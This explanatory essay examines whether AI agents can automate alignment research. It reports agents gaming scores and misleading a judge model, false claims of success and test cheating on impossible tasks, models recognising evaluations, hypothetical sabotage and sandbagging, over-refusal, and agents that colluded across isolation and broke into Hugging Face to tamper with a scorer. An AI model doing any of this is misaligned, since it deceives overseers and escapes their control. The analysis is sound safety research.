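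- They applied the methods to larger models, and the gains held. Accounts of the study give the larger models as both 4.5 and 4.7 times the size of the originals. The first figure is for deception alone, and the second is the largest ratio across all ten failures. The smallest was 1.8.

The models became worse at following detailed instructions after the fix for each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Every drop passed the researchers' check, which was too imprecise to catch a loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic reports in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but Chen and colleagues claim only that the methods "largely" preserve them.

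Chen and colleagues published an earlier version as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. Each failure was familiar enough that other researchers had already built benchmarks for it. The agents would have had no score to improve if a failure were new, or so rare that nobody had thought it worth measuring.

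In the experiment closest to the bootstrapping plan, Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus. Sonnet's best solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

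That is an impressive result for so little training, but the comparison favors Sonnet. Sonnet was trying to raise the same Petri audit score used in the comparison, whereas Anthropic's production training has to address many problems beyond these ten. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which could undo them.

### The comparison with human researchers

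Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. These researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

The people and the agents did not compete on equal terms, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could look at a bad score and try again, but the people submitted each idea once and never saw how it scored, so they could not fix it. This matters a great deal because missing one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

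The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of three points. The highest score will then be about eight points too high on average.

Anthropic's summary makes the difference look even larger, reporting that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception while human researchers closed 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages the proposals of six people. The summary also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. The best human and AI methods for deception shared a core idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question.

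This suggests that the agents gained more from testing and revising their ideas than from starting with better ones. Consistent with this, 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started from human ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. A fairer comparison between people and agents would give people the same scoring program and a week to revise their methods.

A monitor running Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcripts of all 1,601 of the agents' attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the model that approved its methods. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

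The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor detected. The monitor was the same model as the agents it checked, and it relied partly on agents stating their intentions in their chain of thought. One agent, for example, reasoned that resubmitting was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more determined to cheat could do more damage.

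### Research questions without a score

The agents in these experiments could find out quickly whether an idea had worked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent without that advantage. The researchers gave the agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked the people who had written those papers to review what the agent wrote. The agent could not look up the findings because they were not yet public, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

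One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model has shifted from the expected data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and a separate budget for experiments. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference.

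The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six. They were impressed by the engineering, since the agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help. They also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But in the persona project, the agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods and stopped exploring after five hours because the first had given some positive results. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches on limited data, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

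AI reviewers criticised both agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither went back to look for a better approach, even though both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better in Chen and colleagues' study. The tasks and software differed in many ways, but the scoring probably explains much of the gap. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent with a bad idea for reducing sycophancy found out after half an hour of training, and could see on the leaderboard what had worked for others. The agents in the other experiment had to judge for themselves whether their evidence was good enough, which they did worse than anything else.

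The agents showed little sign of cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found that they began with exciting claims but abandoned them when the evidence went the other way, as honest researchers should. On five occasions, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught the error each time. The agents also made a few minor discoveries that interested the reviewers. One found that training a model on only the style of bad behaviour did not make it misbehave more widely, whereas training on insecure code had.

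Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also discloses that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which might have affected the test's design. However, its collaborators did not think the outcome was certain, and their median estimate before the experiment was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

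Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found a better dataset but otherwise failed in similar ways, and it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days. Developers have released stronger models since, so AI systems may already be more capable than these rejections suggest. The team plans to repeat the test on more papers with newer models.

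### What a good score is evidence for

A high score is good evidence that a method works under the conditions tested. To conclude that it works more broadly, people need results from conditions that differ in ways that matter, such as a dataset from another source, a different kind of test, a larger model or a production system. The ten-failures study passed several of these checks, so a director could reasonably conclude that AI agents can find useful fixes for a known failure once people have built several good tests for it.

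The repaired model could still have failures that nobody tested for, so these results don't show that it is safe. They also don't show that AI systems can take over alignment research as a whole. Wen and colleagues think the main difficulty is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations that agents can try to score well on without gaming them. People did most of that design work in these experiments by choosing the benchmarks, deciding what the agents could see and setting the rules that disqualified a method.

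A score can also mislead without anyone cheating. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had never seen, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Anyone shown a large gain on one test should therefore ask for results on tests where the agents were not trying to raise the score.

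The top scores on a leaderboard deserve particular suspicion. Chen and colleagues audited a sample of methods for addressing deception and found that one from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner, so the winner's higher score reflected no measurable gain in safety. They examined only four methods for each of two failures, so this may not hold generally. But if a score keeps rising after an independent measure has stopped improving, the agents may only be learning how to score well on the test.

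Evaluators should also look for easy ways to score well at the expense of something else. For example, a model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing almost everything. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of harm together and rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original did. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but they rejected it because it refused too much. They would have picked it if they had not measured refusals. The best version they accepted scored 21.6.

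People can often expose a shortcut by removing something the method is supposed to need. In the weak-to-strong experiment, they could replace the teacher's labels with random ones. A method that learns from the teacher should get much worse, but one that picks the most common answer would score the same. A PGR above 1 would also need a close look, because it would mean that flawed labels had taught the student better than correct ones.

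*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studies agents that can read and modify the program that scores them. Their hacks often take several steps, each of which might look innocent on its own, so reviewers need the full record of what an agent did as well as its final submission. Rerunning the winning method from scratch, with new random settings and an untouched copy of the scoring program, would catch many lucky scores and some tampering.

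Withheld tests cannot catch a shortcut that works on them too. Wen and colleagues found that some of their agents' tricks in mathematics and coding also worked on test questions from different sources. An agent that picks the most common answer to a competition problem, for example, may usually be right whichever competition the problem comes from. A person who read that agent's method would see immediately that it ignored the teacher. So far the agents' methods have been simple enough for people to check this way, but Wen and colleagues expect that to change if developers reward agents only for their results.

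## Judging research that no score can check

A person who reads an agent's code can see that the agent ignored its teacher's labels. But much alignment research ends in a judgement, such as that a model which is honest in tests will also be honest in use, and reading a judgement closely may not show whether it is right. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems doing this research could lead a developer to a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if none of the systems is trying to deceive anyone.

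### How honest research could reach the wrong answer

Bowkis and colleagues write about a developer that believes its plan has succeeded when it has failed. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agent might be scheming and sabotage the research, or people and agents together might find no way to align the next model, in which case the developer would at least know that it had failed.

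An overall safety assessment is useful only if it is calibrated. If assessors give each of many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should actually be scheming. To estimate that chance, researchers must do at least two things that people do badly: infer from safe tests how a model will behave in dangerous situations, and combine many results that could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues add the choice of which research to pursue, where a mistake may leave a gap that nobody notices.

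Agents that learn these skills from human feedback will also learn human mistakes. Reviewers then overlook those mistakes because they would have made them too, and the developer deploys the model based on the assessment.

The most debatable step is the claim that human judgement of these questions is systematically flawed, and not just uncertain. Bowkis and colleagues support it with cases from the history of science where scientists across whole fields refused to adopt well-supported ideas or put huge effort into unproductive ones. These cases make the claim plausible for alignment, but they don't show how often people would be wrong.

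This problem also affects work that looks clear-cut. An agent that searches for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Each choice is small, but together they determine whether the search could have found anything.

Bowkis and colleagues call it an output-level failure when a single result is wrong. For example, an agent might find that a training method makes a small model honest and wrongly conclude that it will work on a much larger one, even though the code and numbers are correct. In an aggregation-level failure, every result is correct, including its stated uncertainty, but someone combines the results incorrectly. A reviewer who rechecked every paper might catch the wrong conclusion about the larger model, but would miss an aggregation-level failure because each paper is sound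 on its own.

### Ten tests that share one flaw

Suppose a developer runs ten tests on a new model. An aligned model always passes, while a misaligned model passes any given test 20% of the time. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is misaligned. The model passes all ten tests.

If the tests are independent, a misaligned model would pass all ten with a probability of 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. The chance that this model is misaligned is then

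(0.3 × 0.2^10) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2^10 + 0.7) ≈ 0.000000044

which is about 1 in 23 million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets a misaligned model pass them all. The chance that a misaligned model passes by any other route is negligible, so the sum becomes

(0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 0.021

or about 2%. That is nearly half a million times the first answer, from the same ten passes.

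The developer could not discover this by examining the tests one at a time. If a misaligned model passes each test about 16% of the time when there is no shared flaw, its overall pass rate on any single test is still 20%. Comparing the tests in pairs would help only slightly, since a misaligned model would pass both tests in a pair about 7% of the time instead of 4%. To measure this difference, the developer would need many models that it knew to be misaligned in the way the new model might be.

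More tests of the same kind barely help. In this example, the chance of misalignment is 2.3% after three passes, 2.1% after ten, and still 2.1% after a hundred. Passing one more test that lacked the flaw, and that a misaligned model would also pass 20% of the time, would lower the chance to 0.4%. In a safety assessment, how the tests differ therefore matters more than how many there are.

The result depends almost entirely on the 5% chance of a shared flaw, which is itself a fuzzy judgement. If that chance were 1%, the final figure would be 0.4%, and if it were 20%, the final figure would be 7.9%, the same as with a single test. Even 2% may be too high for a plan that repeats the assessment with each generation. If six successive models each carried that risk independently, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one was misaligned.

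Different tests may share the flaw that models can recognise when they are being tested. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found the model wrote about being in an alignment evaluation in 22.1% of samples. The figure was 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. A model that noticed it was being tested might behave well in ten very different tests for that same reason. Writing about an evaluation doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but Apollo said that it made some good results harder to interpret.

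In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers might each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail together. Such correlated failures can also appear suddenly. Many papers might reasonably assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training, and a new model that learned to do so would undermine them all at once.

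Real assessments already rely on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This reasoning is sensible and avoids a lot of repeated work. But if flawed tests had misled Anthropic about Fable 5, similar tests would probably mislead it about Opus 5.

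Engineers who write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, have some methods for this. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which map how claims depend on one another and assign probabilities to the links. These networks help with dependencies that somebody has noticed. A developer could also base its assessment on a few key papers, which would be easier to combine. But if an agent picked the papers, the developer would be trusting the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

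### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has both kinds of fault, but they give five reasons to expect these faults to be harder to find in research done by AI.

Training for human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose a batch of AI research contains 100 statistical slips, of which reviewers notice 90, and 100 overconfident conclusions, of which they notice ten. If training eliminates mistakes in proportion to how often reviewers notice them, the next batch will contain ten slips and 90 overconfident conclusions. Reviewers will find 18 mistakes instead of 100, so the work will seem more than five times as good, but the number they miss will have fallen only from 100 to 82. Training could also teach the AI to make its mistakes more persuasive, which this example leaves out.

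Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours about a similar effect in the board game Go. A program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Human reviewers, like that opponent, have roughly fixed ability.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py, which the model being tested can see. Reviewers might never look for this, because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it. This leak is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but others are subtler. Models can recognise who wrote a text from small clues, so the wording of a test might reveal its purpose in a way no reviewer would think to check.

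Copies of one model are more alike than human colleagues are. Two human teams may have studied under different people and might enjoy proving each other wrong. A thousand copies have the same training data and learned biases, so if one overlooks a possibility, the others may well overlook it too. Counting their agreement as a thousand independent opinions would repeat the mistake in the ten-test example.

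Reviewers under pressure to get through a large amount of research will miss more, and a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections. Ten papers form 45 pairs, while 1,000 papers form nearly 500,000. Even checking every pair would not be enough, because papers can depend on one another as a group when no two of them do. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three facts are independent, but knowing two of them is enough to work out the third.

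Finally, people may be unable to follow some arguments. Suppose an AI system has studied thousands of training runs and found a pattern that predicts when a model will become dishonest, but the pattern corresponds to no human concept. People could check whether its past predictions came true, but they would need to know whether the pattern still predicts dishonesty in a more capable model, and they could not check that.

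These problems would get worse if agents also designed the measures of success. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people designed the measure that agents tried to raise, "performance gap recovered". If an agent invented a subtly flawed measure and thousands of other agents then worked to raise their scores on it, the flaw would affect all their research.

Bowkis and colleagues do not measure any of these five effects, and some are more certain than others. The plan nearly guarantees similarity and volume, because its main attraction is running many copies of a good researcher. Reviewers might learn to spot unfamiliar mistakes as they gain experience with a model. Arguments that nobody can follow are mostly a concern with systems more capable than today's.

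### What current models do when they cannot succeed

The paper's evidence about current models consists mostly of errors that people have caught, such as convincing but false proofs and unfinished work that a model presented as finished. Its two most striking figures are the rates of cheating and of false claims on impossible coding tasks.

According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research measured a 29% rate of false claims for GPT-5.5, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. But GPT-5.5 showed no deception in Apollo's other tests of covert action.

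The other figure is that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts. All Things How, summarising Anthropic's system card, gives the same number and reports that the rate fell to 12.5% with instructions not to game the tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same instructions reduced the rate only from 45% to 37.5%. Bowkis and colleagues quote only the 45%, which hides this improvement. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, the older Opus 4.5 also cheated 45% of the time by default and 25% with the instructions, so progress has not been steady. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of another Anthropic system card, gives rates for Claude Mythos Preview of 37.5% by default and 20% with the instructions.

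Serious misbehaviour is much rarer in ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples included making up research results. At that rate, a research programme of 100,000 tasks would contain about 250 such incidents. Newer models are not reliably better. Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously evaluated. OpenAI also found the GPT-5.6 models more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

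The testers could count false claims of success because they knew that the tasks were impossible. If a developer asks an agent to establish that the next model is safe, and the available methods can't do so, the developer doesn't know that the task is impossible. These figures suggest that an agent in that position might report success anyway, but they don't measure how often people would believe it.

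### Why trial and error may come too late

Most sciences eventually correct their mistakes, as physics did with the aether, because somebody builds on a mistaken result and finds that it doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues note that this happens less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify, and that a whole field's credibility can decline as well as improve. At any given moment, researchers might be unable to tell whether most alignment research is right or wrong.

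A misaligned superintelligence might leave no chance to correct the mistake. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay contrasts this with capability research, where companies can measure progress by revenue and try again after a failure. The reader concludes that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

Developers still learn from failures in use. After the attack by OpenAI's agents, for example, the company tightened its controls without first having to solve alignment. If misalignment in later models also begins with visible and fairly harmless incidents, developers will have several chances to notice that their assessments are too optimistic. They will have fewer if a model behaves well until it can do serious damage.

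Irving expects the evidence to become less reliable at about the point where models surpass people. He told 80,000 Hours that all the reassuring experience so far comes from training situations where people can still mostly judge what a model does. He also sees no strong argument that a model that cheats in small ways would behave better once it could carry out a larger and more harmful plan. Nobody has data on models past that point, so he may be wrong about an abrupt change, but developers also have little basis for assuming a gradual one.

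### Training on easier tasks

If human feedback is unreliable on the hardest research questions, developers could train agents on easier ones and hope the skill carries over, which researchers call generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that must design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Such a design is hard to mark, so the developer instead trains the agent to predict how models will score on existing honesty tests, which a computer can mark.

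An agent that predicts these scores well may have learned a great deal about what makes models honest, or only what makes them pass these particular tests. If the tests miss some kind of dishonesty, the agent could predict every score correctly and still design experiments that miss it too. The developer trained the agent on predictions because its designs are hard to mark, so the developer cannot detect this problem by marking them.

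Some people in the industry expect that training models on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will also make them good at uncheckable ones. They can point out that models already write well, although good writing has no precise definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are fairly good at recognising good writing, so developers could train models directly on human opinion. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how well they will do on tasks where human opinion is wrong.

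Irving has disagreed with Dario Amodei about generalisation since they worked together at OpenAI. Irving recalled to 80,000 Hours that Amodei thought a model trained to behave well would keep behaving well as developers made it more capable. Irving became more doubtful partly because of Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it on poetry, it still answered factual questions inoffensively but would write horribly racist poems.

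Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and a more capable one would be more likely to understand that a rule about racism also covers poems. Irving accepts that generalisation probably improves with capability, but says that newer models still make odd mistakes. Claude Fable once treated his question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack. These are only anecdotes, and in the Fable case the model was too cautious. The weak-to-strong experiments are better evidence. They found large gains on small models but no measurable gain in Anthropic's production system.

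Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the change from training to use, because developers can continue training a model on data from its use. They see two solutions to the main problem. Researchers could come to understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or they could find a way to check the hard task. In the meantime, they suggest testing different kinds of training on finished research projects too recent to be in a model's training data. Because researchers already know how those projects turned out, they could see which easy tasks best prepared an agent for the hard judgements.

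### Helping people judge the hard tasks

Developers could also improve human judgement by choosing and training reviewers more carefully, or by requiring agents to point out the most important decisions in their work. They could use the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately, see a summary of what the others think, and then revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues think these measures would help but would not be enough, because human judgement is too limited.

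Scalable oversight, such as dividing a hard question into easier parts, is more ambitious. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it will work well for a safety assessment, partly because some of the parts will still be fuzzy. One part might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about whether the next model is scheming, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

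The other doubt is about combining the answers. The usual design for a debate between two AI systems treats the disputed claim as a chain of logical steps. If the claim is false, at least one step must be false, and the honest side can point the judge to it. But an overconfident safety assessment might contain no false step. In the ten-test example, the model passed each test, and the mistake was treating the passes as independent. The honest side could win by pointing out the flaw the tests shared, but only if it knew about it.

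Irving told 80,000 Hours about a similar problem in experiments with people that Beth Barnes led at OpenAI. Pairs of people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed weaknesses in the rules one by one until she found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither debater knew where. The honest debater could say only that the argument seemed wrong, and the dishonest one would then ask why nobody could find the mistake if there was one.

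Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Irving says there is still no good solution and that the problem could affect every method of scalable oversight, although he isn't certain it will. Greater capability would help an honest debater find more of the mistakes, but it could also let a dishonest one make longer arguments.

Experiments on current models may not settle the matter. Irving said in June 2026 that models could debate for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declined, while people can debate for hours. An experiment with such models could succeed because the debates are too short for the problem to arise. He thinks the companies' mixture of oversight, character training and monitoring could work, but that no oversight method now in use is sure to work for much more capable systems. Irving co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million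 for a more theoretical approach, so he has some interest in the companies' methods looking inadequate.

Bowkis and colleagues propose one way to make the evidence easier to combine. An agent would replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that carry as much of their information as possible. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and the accuracy of its predictions would serve as a score. People could then read a handful of studies instead of thousands. But if the original papers shared a mistaken assumption, a perfect summary would contain it too.

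### Whether checkable work can improve the rest

Human alignment researchers make all these mistakes even without AI. They share assumptions, favour results their colleagues will like and cite papers they have not checked. The argument is a reason to be less confident in a safety assessment than the amount of evidence behind it would suggest. It is a reason to prefer human research only if people could do enough of it in time, and the case for automation is that they probably couldn't.

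AI systems might even reduce some of the faults. An agent could read a thousand papers, list the assumptions they share and rerun the experiments without those assumptions, which no human reviewer has time to do. Resolution plans to have models check their work against models from another family, which should remove some of the correlation between copies of the same model. How much it removes would depend on how similar the two families' training data was. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can correctly forecast groups of related events, since that requires the same skill as combining related evidence.

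Carlsmith advises automating the checkable research first, in the hope that it will improve the checking of everything else. Resolution's plan relies on a version of this idea. Mathematical proofs are easy to check, so its agents would go back and forth between proofs and experiments, and a mistaken idea would have to survive both. Resolution's founders admit that their proofs will cover only simplified situations, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Although they are asking donors to fund automated research, they say they are not confident that it will succeed in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming.

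There is also a commercial reason for optimism. Carlsmith observes that companies will have trouble evaluating AI work in capability research and other sciences too, so they will put a lot of effort into solving the problem. But he notes that mistakes in those fields may matter less, so a method good enough for them might not be good enough for alignment. The solutions might also arrive after AI systems have become dangerously capable.

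Researchers could at least measure how well people now catch mistakes. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI work without warning them and counting how many faults they find. If they missed simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find complicated ones. The post concedes that the proposal mostly doesn't work as it stands. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team searches for them with the help of agents. A poor result would be a clear warning, but a good one would be less informative, because the second team would know there were errors to find, and the hidden errors might be unlike those an honest agent makes without realising it.

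## Allowing for AI researchers that are themselves misaligned

The AI researchers in the last section made honest mistakes. A misaligned one could do more harm, because it would help train and assess a successor that might share its aims. Critics say this makes the plan circular, since developers would need a trustworthy AI to research how to build one.

### Whether the plan is circular

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, made the main argument behind this objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). His argument concerns a "pivotal act", a task big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. According to *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, he thinks an AI weak enough to be safe would be too weak to perform one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, restates this as "Weak systems won't get it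 done" and adds Yudkowsky's premise that nobody gets a second chance after creating a powerful unsafe system.

The argument, applied to alignment research, is that any system able to solve the problem would already be dangerous. It would have to understand how an AI could deceive the people training it in order to design training that prevents this, and it could use that understanding to deceive its own developers. A weaker system would be safe to consult but could not solve the problem.

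Carlsmith, by contrast, expects AI systems to be capable of expert alignment research by the time they could take control from people, and probably earlier. Even if Yudkowsky is right that the ability to take control comes first, the plan is circular only if people cannot align the first AI researcher themselves. Anaesthetists could easily kill their patients, but hospitals find ones they can trust. Carlsmith thinks a roughly human-level researcher would be much easier to align than a superintelligence, though he accepts that this is disputable. Human experts could at least follow most of what it did.

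Recent experiments provide a limited test of both positions. The agents that found fixes for ten known failures did useful safety research without, as far as anyone can tell, being able to seize control from people. So for research that can be scored, AI systems have become useful before becoming that dangerous. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that making a small model less sycophantic is nowhere near the decisive task he had in mind. When agents worked on open-ended questions, reviewers rejected both of their papers. Nobody yet knows how capable a system must be to do research that no score can check, and the objection remains serious for that kind of research.

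The reply has two other weaknesses. "Human-level" describes one copy, but thousands of copies working together may do things that no single copy could. The reply also covers only the first AI researcher. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, says that "once the models are qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down." In the same article, Amodei expects problems to be especially likely as systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful. When OpenAI announced its plan in 2023, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that he could not see how it made "the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder". A good first researcher gives developers more help with those parts, but they still have to solve them.

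If human-level research is not enough, Carlsmith sees two options left. People could decide not to build superintelligence, or first make human researchers more capable, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers. He thinks automated research would still be useful, because it could produce evidence of how bad the situation was. But a misaligned system would have a reason not to produce that evidence.

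### Sabotage, withheld effort and carelessness

A misaligned researcher's effect on a research programme depends on how it is misaligned. An agent that hacks its rewards cuts corners wherever the scoring allows. If that spoils 20 of a programme's 100 studies, reviewers who thoroughly recheck ten at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one bad one. If they find one, they will know they have a problem and can improve the scoring.

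A saboteur trying to steer the programme to a particular wrong answer might need to spoil only the two studies that matter most to the safety assessment. The same random recheck would then have a 19% chance of finding at least one of them. Reviewers could do better by rechecking the most important studies first, if they know which those are. If they miss both spoiled studies, the developer is worse off than if it had done no research, because it will trust a successor it would otherwise have been suspicious of.

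An agent could also withhold effort, which researchers call sandbagging. It keeps its best ideas to itself, but everything it hands in is correct, so rechecking its work finds no mistakes. The programme takes longer, and its managers may overestimate the problem's difficulty or underestimate the agent's ability. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment stopped exploring early, with more than half of their AI budget unspent. There is no reason to think they did so on purpose, but a sandbagging agent might hand in much the same paper.

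Sabotage and sandbagging also undermine a hope from the last section that companies will learn to evaluate AI research in every field because they need it to make money. Carlsmith points out that a scheming system might do excellent work in other fields and poor work in alignment. Capability research would then speed up while safety research fell behind, and a developer could learn little about the quality of its safety research from good results in capability research.

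Carlsmith sees three ways to automate alignment research despite the risk of scheming. Scheming might not arise in the systems developers want to use. If it does, developers might detect and prevent it. If they can't, they could try to get good research out of a system that is scheming. He finds this last option "quite scary" and thinks it would probably need strong methods for judging the research itself, which developers lack for conceptual questions.

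### Catching misalignment over and over

Sam Bowman's 2025 essay for Anthropic, *Putting up Bumpers*, argues for relying on detecting misalignment. He assumes that researchers can't predict whether an attempt to align a model will work, but can probably tell afterwards if it has gone badly wrong. The developer trains a model and audits it in several very different ways, such as looking inside the model for signs of its aims and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier point in training and tries again. When the audits stop finding warning signs, the developer starts using the model and keeps monitoring it. Anthropic did a small version of this when it found an unfinished Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and partly corrected the problem by adjusting the training.

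Bowman accepts that no single check will be reliable enough. He hopes that no early human-level system could get past half a dozen of them at once, which depends on how independent they are. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, and each of six independent checks misses half of those. A misaligned model then has a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six. If the developer keeps trying until some model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is

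(0.5 × 1/64) ÷ (0.5 × 1/64 + 0.5) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5%. But if all six checks rely on the model writing down its intentions, they may amount to only one check, and the figure is 33%.

The result also depends on how hard alignment is. If 95% of attempts produced a misaligned model, a model that passed the same six independent checks would have a 23% chance of being misaligned. The developer would need about 15 attempts on average to get a pass, compared with two in the easier case. So a long series of failures is a reason to put less trust in the model that finally passes.

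Bowman describes the same danger as selection pressure. When developers retrain a model until it passes their checks, they may be selecting for models that evade those checks. He thinks a developer with excellent checks might retrain and retest thousands of times without weakening them much, while a developer with only two or three checks could be misled after a few rounds. The arithmetic above also treats each attempt as independent, which is optimistic because retraining can teach a model to hide its intentions, as it did in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

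Bowman doesn't expect the method to work forever. Systems that reason far better than people may get past the checks in ways no human tester would have thought of. He hopes that by then early human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research and will have found something better. The bumpers are therefore an answer to the circularity objection as well as a safeguard, since they are supposed to supply the first trustworthy researcher. He adds that this could be slow and expensive, because each warning might mean throwing away part of a training run, and that it will work only if competition and regulation give developers as much time as they need.

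### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI had given them exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym, each of which required using a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises could not be done that way, and the agents responsible for the break-in had usually been given one of these.

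The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages on a shared system. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They soon worked out how to calculate the hidden data for any exercise, which gave them the answers. They could have passed by handing these in, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents started large joint projects to fool or tamper with the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

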